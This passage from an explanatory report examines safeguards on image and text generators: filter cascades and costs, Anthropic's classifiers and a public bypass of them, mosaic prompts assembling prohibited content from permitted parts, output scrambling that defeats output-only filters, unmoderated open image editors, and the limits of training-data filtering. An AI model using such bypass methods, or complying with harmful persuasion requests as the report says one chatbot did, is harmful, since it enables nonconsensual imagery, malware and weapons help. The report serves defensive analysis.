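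Ball and colleagues also show that if a generator has been sabotaged so that it shares a secret key with an attacker, even a filter with much more computing power than the generator can't recognize the attacker's prompts. A company that trains its own generator has less reason to worry about this than one that uses somebody else's.

For most providers, the more immediate problem is cost. Suppose it costs one cent to generate a picture and one cent each time an equally demanding filter runs. Checking both the prompt and the picture would triple the cost of the request. A provider can save money by running a cheap check on everything and the expensive checks only on suspicious requests:

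average checking cost = cheap check + share sent on × expensive checks

If generating a picture costs 1 cent and the expensive checks cost 2 cents, running those checks on every request adds 200% to the cost of generation. If a 0.02-cent check screens every request first and sends 5% on to the expensive checks, the average cost of checking is 0.02 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.12 cents, which adds only 12%.

The drawback is that an attacker has to get past only the lightweight check, since the more compute-intensive filter never examines what that check accepts. In the streaming-video test described earlier, checking only the suspicious parts let through more than twice as many harmful frames as checking every part.

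### Evidence from text chatbots

Anthropic has tried to build strong filters for text at a reasonable cost. Its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, check both the prompts sent to its chatbot Claude and Claude's answers. Anthropic lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content, has a language model produce many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on these examples.

In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and at least one participant found a general method that got through every stage of the challenge.

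In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that uses less compute. A light check based on Claude's internal activations screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Ball and colleagues' results cover filters that work without access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out this approach. It may also reduce the weakness of a light first check, because the check can use the chatbot's own interpretation of the request.

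This is good evidence that filters can become both stronger and less intrusive, but Anthropic designed these filters mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed, correct answers, so blocking most of them may stop the attempt, whereas a single prohibited image that gets through is already a complete violation. The rules on weapons are also clearer than those on satire or degrading edits.

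More capable models don't automatically refuse less, either. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent chatbots to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain such a large gap between leading companies' models, so it probably reflects what each company chose to train its model to refuse. Because the requests weren't disguised, the test doesn't show how well any of these models would resist attempts to bypass their refusals.

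### Prohibited wholes from permitted parts

In most of the compositional attacks described earlier, one system received all the parts and could have considered them together. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a harder case, in which the user requests each part in a separate conversation and puts them together elsewhere. They call this a mosaic prompt and write the result as

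w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A user can obtain permitted parts e₁ to eₙ and combine them, using a method S, into a prohibited whole w. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't prevent this, because the whole never passes through it. Glukhov and colleagues' main examples are malicious programs made from individually harmless functions.

The same thing can happen with pictures. To get around the earlier rule against misleading voters, a user could generate a picture of a polling station in one conversation and a "Closed" sign in another, then combine them in ordinary editing software. The provider's output filter couldn't catch the misleading picture because the provider would never receive it.

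In principle, a user can always assemble prohibited content from permitted parts, but the generator may not have contributed much. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user needs to know how to combine the parts. For example, a chatbot that can write single letters can supply every letter of a prohibited text, but this is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the text. Similarly, someone with the skill to assemble a convincing fake from separate generated pictures could probably have made one from ordinary photographs. Better generators supply more realistic parts, but the user still has to combine them into a harmful picture.

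Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that applies even within a single conversation. Suppose a user can have the model scramble its output in a way that only the user knows how to reverse. Any output that looks permitted might then be a scrambled version of a prohibited one. A filter that examines only the output, and must treat the scrambled version like the original, therefore has to allow every output or block every output.

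The proof assumes that the model can carry out any such scrambling exactly. An image generator that still misspells signs can't do this, but a chat model with programming tools might, so the problem becomes more realistic as models improve. The result doesn't cover filters that examine the request and the output together, as some commercial systems already do, because the request may reveal what the output contains.

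The remaining option is to check a customer's history. For biological risks, OpenAI already uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for misuse after the event. It includes its image filter's findings in these reviews and sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse. A similar review might reveal that one customer had requested both the polling station and the "Closed" sign.

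History checks can raise many false alarms because any two pictures could be parts of the same whole. A customer who has made 200 pictures has 19,900 possible pairs, so a monitor that checked every pair with an error rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 20 pairs for that customer alone. Users can also evade the checks by dividing their requests among several accounts or companies, and honest customers may not want a company to keep and examine everything they make.

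Glukhov and colleagues accept that monitoring won't stop every mosaic prompt. They argue that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often face weaknesses they can't eliminate and use access controls and user monitoring to limit the damage.

### Users can switch to open models

A company can keep its filters in place only while it runs the generator itself. Once someone has downloaded an open model, they can remove any separate filter that came with it.

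For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics tested how easily people can find an image editor that won't refuse. The researchers identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on June 25. They gave each of nine models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and the same plain request to undress her, and seven complied.

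Nine tools are too few to estimate the share for the whole site, but visitors were most likely to find these first. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, gives a broader figure from the same investigation, with only 3% of the tools having any moderation. The findings prompted a letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), that expresses serious concern about what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

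The letter also says that people can use these tools in a web browser, through a feature called Spaces, so they don't need the skill or equipment to run a model themselves. Refusal was still possible in this setup, because a website that runs an open model can put filters around it, much as OpenAI does with its own models. The AI Forensics researchers used no tricks and found almost no safeguards, so their test didn't defeat a strong filter.

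In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds tools on Hugging Face that can make nonconsensual intimate images. Hugging Face could presumably do the same and then restrict those tools, but that would not affect copies running on people's own computers.

Refusal is still useful in other generators even though open models exist. People could already download open models when Grok's edit button led to a surge of sexualized images, but many of the button's users might not have looked for special software. Nobody has measured how many moved to other tools after X restricted Grok, so the sharp fall in such images on X may overstate the overall drop in misuse.

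### Removing material from the training data

Users can remove the filters from an open model, so its developer might instead try to build a model that never learned to produce the prohibited content. Removing only the prohibited images from the training data may not be enough, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend, among other measures, removing pictures of children from training collections that contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

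Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing images of children from training data would prevent a model from generating such material. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute and measured how easily a model could still generate an image of a child wearing glasses.

In a comparison of more than 20 automated methods of finding pictures of children, the best found 94%. If a collection of a billion images included 50 million of children, this method would miss three million of them.

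The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections, and asked people to judge the pictures. Filtering made the harmless substitute harder to obtain, but a user still needed at most 12 prompts for a high chance of getting it. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that filtering added up to about 10 prompts. Creţu told him this was "not hard enough to stop a determined user."

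The protection was even weaker for open models. The researchers found that people who have a model's files could restore the missing subject by training the model further, even if the original filtering had been perfect.

Filtering also affected permitted pictures. The filtered models had difficulty drawing playgrounds, and a request for a mother tended to produce an older woman without a baby. A broader filter can be more effective, but it also does more damage to permitted pictures. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers had removed all pictures of people from its training data. The developers couldn't get it to draw a person at all, which would make it useless for most customers.

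The study used a fairly old type of generator and a substitute for the real content, so its figures may not apply to current commercial products. It also tested training-data filtering without refusals, whereas a company that runs its own generator can use both. If filtering the training data makes a violation five times less likely, and a separate output filter blocks 90% of the violations that remain, one in 50 of the original violations would reach a user, even though neither safeguard is especially strong. An open model keeps only the protection from training-data filtering, and only until someone trains it further.

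Labels can reduce some kinds of harm after someone gets past a refusal filter. OpenAI adds information about a picture's origin to the file, along with an invisible watermark called SynthID. These labels can help a news editor recognize a fake photograph, but they don't undo the humiliation of someone shown in a sexualized picture. People running an open model also don't have to add them. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution.

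### Why an incomplete filter can still reduce misuse

In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapted the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of basic statements can capture all of mathematics without contradiction. A provider can add a rule to close one gap, but there will always be another. Attackers can't use the proof to find the next gap, and Vassilev thinks providers should aim to make the search take more resources than attackers have.

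Creţu and colleagues suggest measuring security similarly, by the number of attempts an attacker needs. The table shows how many attempts give a 95% chance of success, using the earlier formula for repeated attempts and assuming that attempts are independent and take one minute each. The last column shows the chance of success if the provider suspends the account after 50 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Time needed | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
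|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 90 | 1.5 hours | 81% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 4.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 208 days | 0.05% |

None of these systems can stop every bypass, but the protection they offer varies widely. RISE's bypass rate for nudity on GPT-Image-2 is 3.3%. At that rate, a patient user could succeed in an afternoon, although someone without RISE's prompts would probably take longer. At 0.001%, almost everyone would give up. Suspending accounts makes the biggest difference in the middle row, if users can't easily open new ones.

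The calculation is too optimistic when users share what they find. The first person to find a working prompt may take 50 hours, but others can copy it in seconds, and Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users openly traded prompts for Grok. Vassilev warns that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it elsewhere. He therefore recommends constant testing, frequent updates, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. By that standard, OpenAI's apparent failure to answer Mindgard's report for more than a month matters as much as the weakness Mindgard found.

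Refusal also affects users differently. Many people who misused Grok in January typed plain requests, so even a filter that euphemisms could defeat would have prevented some of the harm. Someone determined to make a degrading picture of a particular woman can run an open model at home, where no company can refuse the request. Between these two groups are people who try a few rewordings and then either give up or look for another tool, and nobody knows how many do each.
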